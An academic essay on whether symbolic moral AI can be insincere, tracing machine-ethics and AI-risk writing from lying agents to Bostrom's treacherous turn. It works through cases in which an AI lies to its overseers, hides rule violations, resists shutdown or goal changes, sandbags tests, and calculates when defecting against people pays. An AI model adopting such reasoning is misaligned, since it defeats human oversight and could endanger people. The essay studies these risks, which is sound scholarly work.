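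Singh wanted to define messages by the public commitments they create. If a seller's agent states that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday, the buyer cannot tell whether the agent believes it, but by Wednesday the buyer will know whether the parcel came and can hold the seller to the statement. This works well in commerce, where buyers care more about delivery than about motives. It helps much less when someone must decide whether to trust a machine before it has had a chance to do serious harm.

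Singh thought that a question about sincerity had an answer, but that outsiders could not obtain it. His criticism therefore differs from the argument that such a question has no point.

### Artificial liars

Castelfranchi expected the sincerity condition to fail in practice. In "Artificial Liars" (2000), he argued that computers would necessarily deceive people and each other, and that they would not always just be passing on a human's lie. Agents that negotiate, give advice or protect their users' interests have to influence what others believe, and sometimes a false belief works best. For example, a program buying a used car for its user would be little use if it told every seller the most the user would pay.

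Castelfranchi, Rino Falcone and Fiorella de Rosis had already described deception in GOLEM, a simulated world where agents move blocks and can ask each other for help. An agent there could mislead others about its abilities or character to get help it would not otherwise receive. For example, a lazy agent might claim it cannot lift a block because it predicts that its neighbour helps only those who cannot manage alone. The neighbour acts as a judge because it decides whether to help. The example lacks only a moral principle, which the lazy agent would supply if it added that it always did its fair share when it could.

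Micah Clark built a more sophisticated lying program for his 2010 doctoral dissertation at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, "Cognitive Illusions and the Lying Machine". It produces arguments that are invalid but convincing. It keeps its own beliefs about the world separate from its beliefs about what its audience believes. It then compares its own beliefs, the conclusions the audience should reach by reasoning correctly, and the conclusions the audience will probably reach given the mistakes people tend to make.

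To predict those mistakes, Clark used the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models. According to this theory, people reason by imagining possibilities in which the statements they hear are true, and they tend to neglect what would have to be false. A well-known illusion from this research concerns a hand of cards. Exactly one of the following statements is true:

- If there is a king in the hand, there is an ace.
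- If there is no king in the hand, there is an ace.

There is also definitely a king. The hand cannot contain an ace, though most people conclude that it must. Standard logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its "if" part is false, so the statement about having no king is true because there is a king. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the other must be false, and it can be false only if the hand contains a king and no ace.

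A machine could therefore try to make someone falsely believe there was an ace by telling the truth and letting the listener make the mistake. It would still satisfy FIPA's requirement to believe what it said.

Clark tested the machine's arguments on human subjects, who tended to find the fallacious arguments credible and persuasive even when they also saw valid arguments for the opposite conclusion. This is a problem for Moor's persuasiveness test because it suggests that an engineer can design a program that persuades people without reasoning correctly.

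The lying machine does not meet all three conditions for insincerity. It argues about reasoning problems rather than its own conduct, so it professes no moral principle, and its audience has no power over it. But it has a detailed symbolic model of how an audience will react to its arguments, which is probably the hardest part of insincerity to build. If an engineer gave it a task and an overseer who asked "Was that permissible?", it could use the same method to search for the justification the overseer was most likely to accept.

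### A lie that needs only one motive

The deceptive agents described so far have some aim other than morality, such as saving bandwidth or avoiding work. The argument that a symbolic moral agent cannot be insincere assumes that insincerity requires such an aim. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave a reason to doubt this assumption in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874).

Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one with the best total consequences for everyone. Telling people about utilitarianism is also an action, and it may have bad consequences. Sidgwick worried, for instance, that most people would misuse exceptions to ordinary moral rules that a careful few could make safely. He concluded that utilitarianism may give someone good reasons to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and he accepted that this opinion should itself be kept fairly quiet.

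The same reasoning works for a program. Suppose a clinic assigns appointments with a program whose only aim is to help as many patients as possible. It helps 40 more patients a month than the old queue did. A patients' council asks what principle the program follows and can bring back the queue if it dislikes the answer. The program estimates the results of two replies, one of them a lie, and subtracts 5 patients from the lie's score because deception may damage trust in the clinic.

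| Reply to the council | Chance that the council brings back the queue | Expected extra patients helped | Cost of lying | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I help as many patients as possible." | 60% | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| "I put those in greatest need first." | 10% | 36 | 5 | 31 |

The program therefore claims to put the neediest first. If the honest reply carried only a 20% risk, that reply would score 32 and the program would give it, so the program has no general preference for lying.

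This program meets all three conditions for insincerity, and it has only one motive. That motive is not selfish, since the program values staying in use only because of the patients it can help. An ethics module alone selects its actions, as the argument requires. But by its own ethics it should profess a different principle from the one it acts on, so the premise that a symbolic agent acts on the principle it professes fails even when the agent is not motivated by greed, ambition or self-preservation.

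A program that lies for the patients' benefit still leaves the council with a false belief about how it chooses. Someone might reply that its good motive means it is no hypocrite, but the council may also have had excellent reasons for wanting the neediest patients to come first.

Many philosophers regard Sidgwick's conclusion as an embarrassment for utilitarianism. Bernard Williams called it "Government House" utilitarianism, comparing its secretive elite to colonial administrators, and John Rawls held that principles of justice must be ones that everyone could know publicly. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick's position in 2010. Engineers have to deal with the problem before philosophers agree, because a program that maximises welfare and chooses its own statements will follow Sidgwick's reasoning whenever it calculates that doing so would produce the most welfare,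 unless someone adds a rule against it. A strict ban on false statements would stop the clinic's program from giving the reply in the table, but the program could still mislead the council with true statements, as in the example of the king and the ace.

The early utilitarian programs avoided the problem because they did not choose what to say. Before MedEthEx, the Andersons and Armen wrote an adviser called Jeremy, after Jeremy Bentham. The user entered possible actions and estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each would cause, and Jeremy recommended the one with the greatest net pleasure. Its own recommendation was never among the actions it compared, so it could not calculate that a misleading recommendation would do more good. EthEl was safe for a similar reason, because its calculation also left out the choice of what to say, and its justification was a readout of the clause that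 had applied.

### How much machine ethicists used this work

Machine ethics and the research on norm-breaking agents both built on deontic logic. Bringsjord and his colleagues used it for their hospital robots, and the designers of BOID drew on the same tradition to represent obligations that an agent might not fulfil.

Bringsjord is also the closest personal link between machine ethics and artificial lying, because he supervised Clark's dissertation. So a group that had proposed proof as a basis for trusting robots also produced a machine that persuaded people with invalid arguments. In 2012 Bringsjord and Clark published "Red-Pill Robots Only, Please", a short paper opposing robots that give people comforting illusions. Arkin's laboratory had also worked on both ethical and deceptive robots. Leading machine ethicists clearly had access to these ideas, and some were developing them.

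Gordon Briggs, a researcher at Tufts University, made deception central to his 2012 paper *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*. He imagines a robot whose only ethical rule forbids it to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. Because the rule is so simple, any unethical behaviour must come from the robot's beliefs about its situation. The operator wants a red tower destroyed, but it belongs to someone who is absent. The paper is a thought experiment and reports no trials with people.

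The robot refuses a direct order to knock the tower down. But if it does not infer the results of its movements, the operator can place it in front of the tower and tell it to go straight. After Briggs adds this inference, the operator tells the robot that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green. The robot, which Briggs calls GI-1 for "gullible idiot", believes him and drives into the tower. Its successor trusts its own sensors, so the operator claims that the owner has given him the tower, and this robot drives into it too.

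The next version believes nothing the operator says once he has given an unethical order. This defeats the liar, but it also makes the robot useless to an honest person who forgot which tower was which. Briggs concludes that the robot has to find out whether the operator knows the rule, understands that the order would break it, and still wants the robot to go ahead. It could point out what will happen if it goes straight and see whether the operator apologises. Briggs admits that this is difficult, since the robot would be judging the operator's honesty by his own further statements.

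Briggs draws on work by Will Bridewell and Alistair Isaac on how doctors can recognise patients who lie to get painkillers. Their framework tests several explanations of what a patient says, including ignorance and bad intent, against the conversation. Briggs thus connects machine ethics with research on deception, but in his paper the liar is always the human, and the robot's own motives are never in question. He does not discuss BOID or the agents of Boella and van der Torre, although the ideas behind these models could have helped a robot that has to predict whether someone will break a rule.

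The robot he asks for would still have much of what an insincere robot needs. It would represent what its operator knows and wants, and predict how the operator will respond to what it says. If it had its own reason to want the red tower down, it could use the same model to find a story the operator would believe.

The two fields are closer today. Marija Slavkovik, who co-wrote the 2018 survey of machines that know right from wrong, has worked with van der Torre and three others on agents that disobey. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge funding from a machine ethics project in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*. Their work is too recent to show what the field could conceive of before 2015, but it combines ideas that earlier machine ethicists had mostly kept separate.

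One of their examples is a house robot whose owner asks for a third beer. Its battery is low, so it goes to its charger instead, and the owner may be too drunk to notice. They call this "direct disobedience", in which the agent's decision depends on a low chance of being observed. Such an agent tries to hide the violation and avoids any statement from which others could deduce it. In another example, an agent decides whether to post banned images openly, as a protest, or covertly. The lower chance of detection counts 2 points in favour of posting covertly, but the open protest wins by 4 points to 3. One more point for avoiding detection would make covert posting acceptable.

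Slavkovik and colleagues also design an institution that penalizes violations unless the agent offers a good enough justification. At a minimum, the justification must be relevant, fit the agent's account of what happened, and not conflict with reliable evidence. An agent that broke the rule for its own convenience is supposed to have no justification to offer.

But an agent may have an acceptable justification by luck. Suppose a driverless taxi always speeds on empty roads to finish its trips sooner, and one day its passenger happens to have chest pains. The taxi cites the emergency, which is a relevant reason, and the passenger confirms it. The institution waives the fine, even though the taxi would have driven just as fast with a healthy passenger. Slavkovik and colleagues hold that a justification must have some basis in how the agent actually decided. But they also assume that the institution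 does not know the agent's internal design, so to check that basis it would have to look at how fast the taxi drives on other days.

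## Friendly AI writings from 2001 to 2012 and their quarrel with machine ethics

Four years before the machine ethics symposium, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described a machine that only pretends to be good. The near-book-length work is a design for "Friendly AI", meaning AI that makes plans in the real world and benefits people instead of harming them. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He and his colleagues wanted much the same thing as the machine ethicists, but they were thinking about machines that could rewrite their own code and become far more intelligent than people.

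### Friendliness as the only final goal

Yudkowsky's design separates supergoals, which the AI values for themselves, from subgoals, which it values only because it predicts they will lead to something else. A Friendly AI has a single supergoal, Friendliness. It wants to become more intelligent, for instance, only because it predicts that a more capable Friendly AI will do more good.

Value passes from ends to means in proportion to probability. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI rates taking an action at 23.75 and not taking it at 8.94, so the action has an advantage of 14.81. An event with an 83% chance of leading to the action is then worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the AI later revises its ratings and the advantage shrinks to 10.06, the value of the event falls to 8.35. A subgoal has no value of its own, so the AI stops pursuing it once it no longer serves Friendliness.

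In Arkin's drone, a separate layer can block a strike that would serve the mission. Yudkowsky rejected that arrangement, writing that Friendliness "does not overrule other goals" because the other goals get their value from it. The Andersons did something similar on a small scale by counting EthEl's need to recharge among its duties. If Yudkowsky's and the Andersons' designs work as intended, no separate motive competes with the moral one.

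Yudkowsky also thought that machines need not have the selfishness evolution gave people, a view the Andersons later took from Dietrich. Yudkowsky called the idea of an AI rebelling as humans do an "absurdity". Our ancestors lived in tribes where status helped decide who got food and mates, so people evolved to resent exploitation and to want to replace the chief, but an AI has no such history.

Yudkowsky gave a similar explanation of human insincerity. Suppose four equally able people want to be chief. One admits that he wants the perks. Another wants to serve the tribe, and promises to do as well as anyone else. A third also wants to serve it, but wrongly believes that he would do far better than his rivals. The last wants the perks and lies about her abilities. The third does best, because people are good at detecting lies and he believes his own grand promises. Evolution therefore favours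 people who seek power and sincerely believe that their reasons are altruistic. Yudkowsky saw no reason for an AI to develop this bias.

He concluded that programmers should give up the "adversarial attitude" of adding safeguard after safeguard to a machine they expect to betray them, and should instead build an AI that wants to be Friendly. Such an AI would therefore help them design safeguards against its own possible faults.

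### What Yudkowsky wrote about deception

Yudkowsky did not think that people could assume an AI was good because it behaved well, and he discussed concealment in several places. This sets him apart from the machine ethicists, whom he otherwise seems to resemble, though with larger ambitions.

Yudkowsky proposes a rule for young AIs: "Never try to conceal your actions or cognitive state from your human programmers." The rule is a subgoal of Friendliness. An AI with that goal has a reason to keep its programmers accurately informed about itself, because otherwise they can't correct its mistakes. To understand the rule, the AI needs a model of the programmers, including what they believe about it. EthEl had no such model and so could not deceive its overseer, but Yudkowsky's AI would be designed with one so that it could be honest. It would therefore meet one of the three conditions for insincerity.

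Yudkowsky allowed exceptions, such as when the programmers are about to make the AI worse by mistake and hiding something from them would be the Friendly thing to do. This is Sidgwick's problem again, since a good motive recommends deception. Yudkowsky answered that a young AI that thinks it should hide something is more likely to have malfunctioned than to have found a real exception.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 1,000 young AIs malfunction and all 10 want to hide it, while only one of the 990 sound ones has a good reason to hide anything. Then 10 of the 11 AIs that want to hide something are faulty. A sound AI that knows these figures should distrust its own reasons for concealment, however convincing they seem.

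Yudkowsky admitted that an AI that has stopped being Friendly probably won't care about the rule. If this happened to an AI with humanlike intelligence and social reasoning, he wrote, the AI would probably realise that its best course was to "feign Friendliness and conceal any cognitive alteration" until it became superintelligent. He added that it might instead try to bargain with the programmers.

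The AI that feigns Friendliness meets all three conditions for insincerity. Its new goal differs from the one it displays, it has a model of the people who could correct it, and it behaves well because of what they would do if it didn't. It also combines two possibilities that the Andersons kept apart. Like the machine they worried about in 2007, it starts out good and goes bad, but it keeps behaving well after its motive changes.

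Yudkowsky's remedy was a "flight recorder" that stores every input to the AI with its exact timing. If the hardware is deterministic, engineers can later use the recording to reconstruct the AI's state at any moment. They can then search for the instant when it formed the thought "I shall now obscure my intentions", using tools that did not exist when the recording was made. This extends the method that works for EthEl, reading the program, to a machine whose thoughts nobody could read as they happened. It works only if someone can eventually recognise the thought and the recorder has been running since the first version of the AI that could alter its own code.

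A "goal" in Yudkowsky's diagrams could stand for a mass of memories and experiences, so he did not intend his AI to be symbolic in the usual sense. But his argument about feigned Friendliness requires only a goal, a model of the programmers and the ability to plan. Boella and van der Torre's norm-breaking agents had simple versions of all three, written as explicit rules.

He also quoted an account of a real symbolic program in which a rule had inflated its own rating. Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983, invented heuristics (rules of thumb) and rated their worth. One new heuristic's rating quickly rose almost to the maximum of 999. Lenat's team found that whenever a valuable conjecture appeared, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. They eventually protected part of the program's code from changes by its heuristics.

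The heuristic had no model of Lenat and did not predict what he would think, so it was not insincere. But nobody had programmed it to earn credit without doing the work. This arose from readable rules that could modify other rules, and a team that could read the code still had to monitor the program carefully to understand the behavior.

### A paper at the edge of the 2005 symposium

The two groups had some contact from the start of organised machine ethics. Hibbard (2005) submitted *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* to the AAAI symposium. In it he argued that people had to accept their own motives but could design those of intelligent machines. He wanted the machines to learn from rewards and to value the long-term happiness of all humans, as expressed by people.

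Critics in online discussions had objected that a machine with this goal would manufacture huge numbers of smiling dolls. Hibbard replied that this was absurd, because a superintelligent machine would recognise people and their happiness better than we do. His reply seems to miss the point, because a machine could know that a doll is not happy and still have no reason to stop making dolls if its goal is to maximise smiles. Yudkowsky made a similar objection in 2008, using microscopic smiley faces instead of dolls.

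Hibbard recognized that the goal of human happiness might lead a machine to cause the deaths of inconsolably unhappy people. To prevent this, he suggested that the machine keep counting them after death, at the lowest possible level of happiness.

Hibbard also wrote that machines might simulate happiness to be more pleasant company, although they would not need the emotion as a motive. So his paper, submitted to the field's founding symposium, described a machine displaying a feeling it did not have in order to affect people. He treated this as a courtesy, but it becomes more worrying if those people are also deciding whether to keep the machine.

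### A motive that nobody programmed

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI has nothing to hide until some fault damages its goal. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even an AI in perfect working order could come into conflict with its makers. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that an AI will have unless its designers counteract it. Without careful design, he wrote, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

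The argument assumes that the robot chooses whichever action leads to the most chess wins. Suppose it expects to win two games a day. If its owner switches it off tonight, it will win no more games, but if it disables the switch and runs for another year, it will win 730. If taking over a second computer would double its rate, the total rises to 1,460. The robot works out that staying on and acquiring computers would help it win at chess, even though nobody gave it a desire to live or to own property. The same calculation works for almost any other goal.

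The robot also has a reason to protect its goal of winning at chess. If someone reprograms it to play draughts, it will win fewer games of chess, which is a worse outcome under its current goal.

Yudkowsky had described such "convergent subgoals" in 2001, along with some exceptions. A machine whose goal is to finish one task permanently has no reason to survive afterwards, and a machine whose goal is to shut itself down has no reason to survive at all. He did not consider these subgoals a fatal problem, because a Friendly AI would pursue them only as far as they served Friendliness. Omohundro put more emphasis on the danger of the subgoals themselves.

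Omohundro's argument undermines the idea that a symbolic moral agent has no motive for insincerity unless someone adds one. If a program's only goal is to help patients, staying in operation serves that goal, as it did for the clinic's appointment program, so the moral goal itself gives the program a motive to protect itself. The argument does not apply to EthEl, which compares only a few actions, none of which is disabling its off switch. The drives Omohundro describes arise only in a machine that can choose among many actions and predict their consequences well.

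Even then, a chess robot can protect itself without pretending, for example by barricading the door. It has a reason to pretend only if it predicts that people will switch it off when they learn what it wants, and that a show of good behaviour will stop them.

### Four assumptions about artificial moral agents

Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) addressed machine ethicists directly in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, a short paper for a computing and philosophy conference at the University of Tokyo. They argued that much of the field's work relied on assumptions that might not hold for machines with human-level or greater abilities.

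| Assumption | Why it may fail |
|---|---|
| People design the machine, and it cannot alter its own architecture. | A more capable machine might rewrite its goals, so it needs goals that it would not want to rewrite. |
| People are more powerful than the machine, so they can make cooperation worth its while. | It might become able to impose its preferences by force, so it must want what humanity wants for its own sake. |
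| Designers can test the machine in conditions very like those in which it will work. | Its knowledge, abilities, surroundings and incentives will change, and motives that once produced harmless behaviour may become catastrophic. |
| Designers can improve the machine gradually, under human supervision. | Its intelligence might increase so suddenly that it acts on whatever goals it has at the time. |

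Shulman and colleagues accepted that these assumptions suited the near future. The assumptions suit EthEl, which cannot rewrite its clauses or overpower a nurse, so the paper warns about extending the field's methods but does not criticize the robots the field had already built.

The assumption about power comes closest to the question of sincerity. A machine that cooperates because people are stronger resembles Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest only as long as honesty is good for trade. But such a machine may be open about its reasons. The 2009 paper discusses what happens when the incentives change, and does not describe a machine that conceals its motives before they do. Shulman examined when an AI would do better by aggression than by cooperation in a separate paper in 2010.

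As a remedy, Shulman and colleagues recommended moving towards what the computer scientist Gary Drescher calls a "choice machine", which represents the outcomes it values and selects actions to bring them about. Drescher's "situation-action machine" follows rules that link particular circumstances to particular responses. It performs badly in new situations because its goals are only implicit in those rules. EthEl is closer to a situation-action machine, while Winfield's robots, which simulate outcomes and rank them, are a small step towards a choice machine.

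A situation-action machine can mislead people only in ways its rules already contain, whereas a choice machine could discover for itself that misleading them works. The flexibility that would help a choice machine act well in unfamiliar situations would also help it pretend if its values were wrong.

### The trouble with a separate conscience

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues rejected the idea of "an extra conscience module that constrains the AI despite its preferences". They wanted designers to find an AI that prefers to be Friendly.

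An AI that can predict the effects of changing its own goals will usually try to keep the ones it has. Friendly AI writings illustrated this with Gandhi, who does not want to kill people. If someone offered him a pill that would make him want to, he would refuse it, because taking it would lead to killing. This is reassuring if the AI's goals are good. But an AI with bad goals would refuse a change that improved them, and if it could not refuse openly, it might try to avoid being offered one.

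Yudkowsky and colleagues did describe such an AI. They pointed out that humans need scarce resources to survive, and that an AI may have other uses for them. Their example was AIs that had evolved to reproduce as much as possible and would rather spend those resources on reproduction than on supporting people. Such AIs "might actively mimic safe benevolence until they became powerful", because people who discovered their goals could destroy them. These AIs are unsafe from the beginning, unlike Yudkowsky's AI of 2001, which is Friendly until something goes wrong. Dietrich could have accepted the example because these AIs evolved, but the paper's wider point about resources also applies to designed machines.

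Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) argued that a powerful machine would treat moral rules outside its goals as obstacles. It could delete the code that contained them or build other machines without them. This is a fair objection to putting something like Arkin's governor in a machine that understands its own construction. The drone in Arkin's simulation could neither delete its governor nor build machines without one, because its mission controller didn't represent the governor.

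Muehlhauser and Helm argued that moving the rules inside the goals does not solve the problem, because somebody still has to specify them. They imagined a "Golem Genie" that would return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral theory people gave it, exactly as stated and throughout the universe. If the theory were that pleasure should be maximized, the genie would fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one blissful experience, and if it were that suffering should be minimized, the genie would painlessly kill everyone. They suggested basing a machine's goals on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to do this.

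They also doubted that a machine could safely learn ethics from examples. They retold a well-known story, possibly a legend, about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. The network did well, even on pictures left out of its training, but failed when the researchers took more pictures of the same forest. Someone eventually noticed that all the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. EthEl's rule also came from examples, but only 18 combinations of scores were possible, and the Andersons could check them all.

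Muehlhauser and Helm knew the machine ethics literature well. They cited the Andersons on the need to avoid vagueness, and listed the Andersons' use of Ross's duties among the theories they had no room to test. They also quoted Moor's remark that "More powerful machines need more powerful machine ethics". Moor, who had earlier classified ethical machines, co-edited the 2012 volume in which their chapter appeared, and so helped to publish arguments about machines that might escape human control.

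### Three different worries

Writers often run together three reasons for doubting a machine that has behaved well so far. An invented care-home robot can illustrate them.

- **The designers specified the wrong goal.** They tell the robot to minimise falls, and it keeps the residents in bed.
- **The goal does not carry over to new situations.** The robot learns from nurses' decisions on a ward where everyone is frail, and comes to treat sitting still as good for people. It then discourages patients on a rehabilitation ward from walking.
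- **The robot hides its goal.** It aims to minimise falls, but predicts that the nurses will reprogram it if they see it confining people. It helps residents to walk until the nurses trust it with the night shift.

Only the last robot is insincere. The others would behave the same way whether or not an inspector was present, so the nurses could discover the problem by watching them in the right conditions.

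| Text | Wrong goal | Failure to carry over | Hidden goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2001) | An AI whose only goal is to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the solar system into computers. | An AI that somebody always asks the time just after six answers "six" when it is past seven. | A failed AI feigns Friendliness until it is superintelligent. |
| Shulman and colleagues (2009) | People cannot easily identify the sources of their own moral intuitions. | Motives that were harmless become catastrophic as the machine and its incentives change. | Not discussed |
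| Yudkowsky and colleagues (2010) | An AI with the explicit values of 1800 fights to restore slavery. | Many designs look safe at first but are dangerous once the AI is powerful. | Unsafe AIs mimic benevolence. |
| Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) | The Golem Genie enforces a flawed moral theory. | The network learns the weather instead of the tanks. | They note that a powerful machine need not be honest, but their examples do not depend on pretence. |

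Hibbard's smiling dolls are an example of a wrong goal. By Omohundro's argument, either of the first two problems could turn into the third, because a machine with a faulty goal has a reason to protect it. If the machine also understands that its designers would correct the fault, it has a reason to hide the fault from them.

The remedies differ too. Careful moral philosophy might help with a wrong goal, and testing in more varied conditions might reveal a failure to carry over. But more testing could make concealment harder to detect, because it would give the machine practice in recognising tests. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter still forthcoming in 2012, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that for a machine with general intelligence engineers "must verify what the system is trying to do". Their reason was that nobody can check such a machine's behaviour in every situation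 it might meet, rather than that it might conceal its goals. But a care home would need the same check before giving the last robot the night shift.

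## Bostrom's treacherous turn and good behavior as a means

People usually decide whether to trust a machine by its past behavior. In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how this could end in disaster even if the machine had passed every test. The central passage, also circulated as the excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, is a story that begins with ordinary robots.

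### A record of safer and safer machines

In the story, AI systems gradually come to operate trains, cars and military vehicles. A driverless truck drives into oncoming traffic and a drone fires at civilians. Investigators trace these accidents to the AI's errors of judgement, so engineers build smarter systems, which crash less and kill fewer bystanders. People conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

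A research group then develops a general AI that can improve itself. The researchers test it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the outside world, and it behaves more reassuringly as it becomes more intelligent. Anyone who still objects has to explain away a long history of false alarms, a clear statistical trend and excellent test results, while large industries and many scientific careers depend on going ahead. The researchers release the AI, and it destroys them and everyone else.

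The statistical trend is weaker evidence than it looks. The early accidents came from errors, so the trend shows that smarter machines make fewer errors. A machine with a harmful aim would also make fewer errors as it became smarter, including the error of revealing its aim too soon.

In Bostrom's "treacherous turn", an AI cooperates better as it becomes smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and reshapes the world according to its own values.

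The disaster in the story depends on other premises too. Danaher lists three in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). The first superintelligent machine might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and most final goals would give the machine reasons to acquire resources that people need. Critics reply that engineers can simply test the machine before they release it. Bostrom's answer is the treacherous turn, in which an unfriendly AI that understood its situation would behave well during the test because it wanted to be let out.

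Such an AI meets all three conditions for insincerity, as did the machines feigning benevolence that Yudkowsky had already described. In Bostrom's story, the safety test itself is the AI's reason for pretending, because the testers decide whether it achieves its goals.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates the treacherous turn with Shakespeare's King Lear, who asks his three daughters to declare how much they love him before he divides his kingdom among them. The two eldest make extravagant speeches, receive the land and later turn on him. Cordelia, who does love him, refuses to compete and gets nothing. Lear had told his daughters what the reward was and how to earn it, and his test ranked the insincere daughters above the sincere one.

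### Planned and discovered turns

Bostrom describes two ways a treacherous turn could happen. In a planned turn, the AI already wants something its makers would not allow, so it behaves well while it gains strength. In a discovered turn, it behaves well until it finds a better way to achieve the goal it was given.

His example of a discovered turn is an AI whose final goal is to "make the project's sponsor happy". At first, it can do this only in roughly the way everyone intended, by answering questions helpfully, having a delightful personality and making money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would make him happier, and more reliably. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) gives a similar example, in which a machine meant to satisfy people's preferences alters their brains so that they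 want whatever is easiest to provide.

Before it thinks of the electrodes, the sponsor's AI is not insincere. It chooses its conduct for its effect on the sponsor, who is judging it, but if he asked why it was so helpful, it could truthfully answer that it wanted to make him happy. Once it thinks of the electrodes, it can implant them immediately if nobody can stop it. Otherwise it may start pretending, hiding the idea until it is stronger.

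| Kind of turn | Why the AI behaves well at first | When it is insincere |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | It wants people to trust it until it can overpower them. | From the start |
| Discovered when the AI is already strong | It knows no better way to achieve its goal. | Never |
| Discovered while the AI is still weak | It knows no better way, and later wants to hide the one it has found. | From the discovery onwards |

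An inspector looking for deception on the first day could catch only a treacherous turn that the system had already planned. In the other cases the system is not yet deceiving anyone, so the inspector would have to notice that the best way to achieve its goal would be terrible.

Bostrom warned against interpreting the treacherous turn too narrowly. An AI might not care about its own survival if it expected its makers to replace it with another AI that had a similar goal. It might then deliberately malfunction in some interesting or reassuring way. Engineers who examined the failure would believe they had learned something and put more trust in the next system. The AI might also fail difficult tests on purpose to hide how capable it had become.

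Hibbard, whose paper the organisers of the 2005 symposium rejected, reached a related conclusion in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). An AI that maximises some quantity may calculate that cooperating is the best way to do so. It could influence millions of people more easily if they loved it, so it would have a reason to make itself lovable. In 2005 Hibbard had suggested that machines might simulate happiness to be pleasant company, but by 2014 he was treating people's affection as a source of power for the machine.

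### When defection pays

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI's decision to attack depends on how the value of cooperating compares with the values of successful and failed aggression. An AI that might well lose has less reason to fight than one that is sure to win. The short calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers.

Let *p* be the chance that defection succeeds. Success is worth *V* to the AI, failure is worth *L*, and continued cooperation is worth *C*. On average, defecting is worth

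*pV* + (1 − *p*)*L*

The AI defects if this is greater than *C*. Subtracting *L* from both sides gives *p*(*V* − *L*) > *C* − *L*. As long as success is better than failure, the AI can divide by *V* − *L*, so it defects when

*p* > (*C* − *L*) / (*V* − *L*)

If *V* = 100, *L* = 0 and *C* = 20, the threshold is 20/100, or 20%. An AI with a 15% chance of success would cooperate, because defecting would be worth only 15 to it on average. The table shows what happens when one of the values changes.

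| Situation | *V* | *L* | *C* | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 100 | 0 | 20 | 20% |
| Failure is much worse for the AI. | 100 | −60 | 20 | 50% |
| People give a cooperative AI more of what it wants. | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| The AI has modest wants, so winning adds little. | 25 | 0 | 20 | 80% |

The last two rows correspond to Shulman's proposals for reducing the risk if nobody can build a reliably safe AI. He suggested building systems whose demands people could satisfy with few resources, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between the rewards of cooperation and of successful aggression. If the AI values victory less than cooperation, the threshold rises above 100% and it never defects. A reader made this point in a comment on Joe Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, writing that an AI might find it easy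 to take over the world but would not bother if doing so left it even one paperclip worse off overall.

None of these measures makes the AI sincere. An AI with an 80% threshold cooperates in more circumstances than one with a 20% threshold, but each cooperates because doing so serves its goals.

Adding a second period can change the AI's decision. With the original values, suppose the AI has a 30% chance of success today and will have a 90% chance next year, because people will have given it more responsibility. Defecting today is worth 30 on average and cooperating forever is worth 20, so under the single-period rule it would defect today. But cooperating for a year and then defecting is worth 90 on average, so it waits. An observer who knew the rule but not the AI's prospects might take its good behaviour as a sign that defecting was worth less than cooperating.

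Waiting is risky because the engineers might change the AI's goal or switch it off in the meantime. If either would leave it with nothing, the expected value of waiting is 90 multiplied by the chance that it gets through the year intact. This is more than 30 as long as that chance is greater than one in three, so the AI would reveal itself early only if the chance of interference were more than two in three. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) derived more general thresholds, which depend on how much the AI values the future, how likely people are to shut it down and how much it would lose from a confrontation.

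In a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky wrote that a machine built to maximise paperclips would show no sign of its real values until it was nearly certain of victory. That is the best policy if waiting is safe, but Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, pointed out that a rival AI might act first. In the example, a 75% chance of losing to a rival during the year would reduce the value of waiting to 22.5, so the AI would strike today if it had a 30% chance of success. If the rival's victory would also leave a cooperative AI with almost nothing, say *C* = 2, the chance of success needed to justify striking would fall to 2%.

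Sotala added that an AI might turn on its makers only to gain more independence, not to conquer the world. An early turn could therefore fail and still kill millions of people. It would at least be visible, whereas an AI with no rivals and plenty of time could behave impeccably for years.

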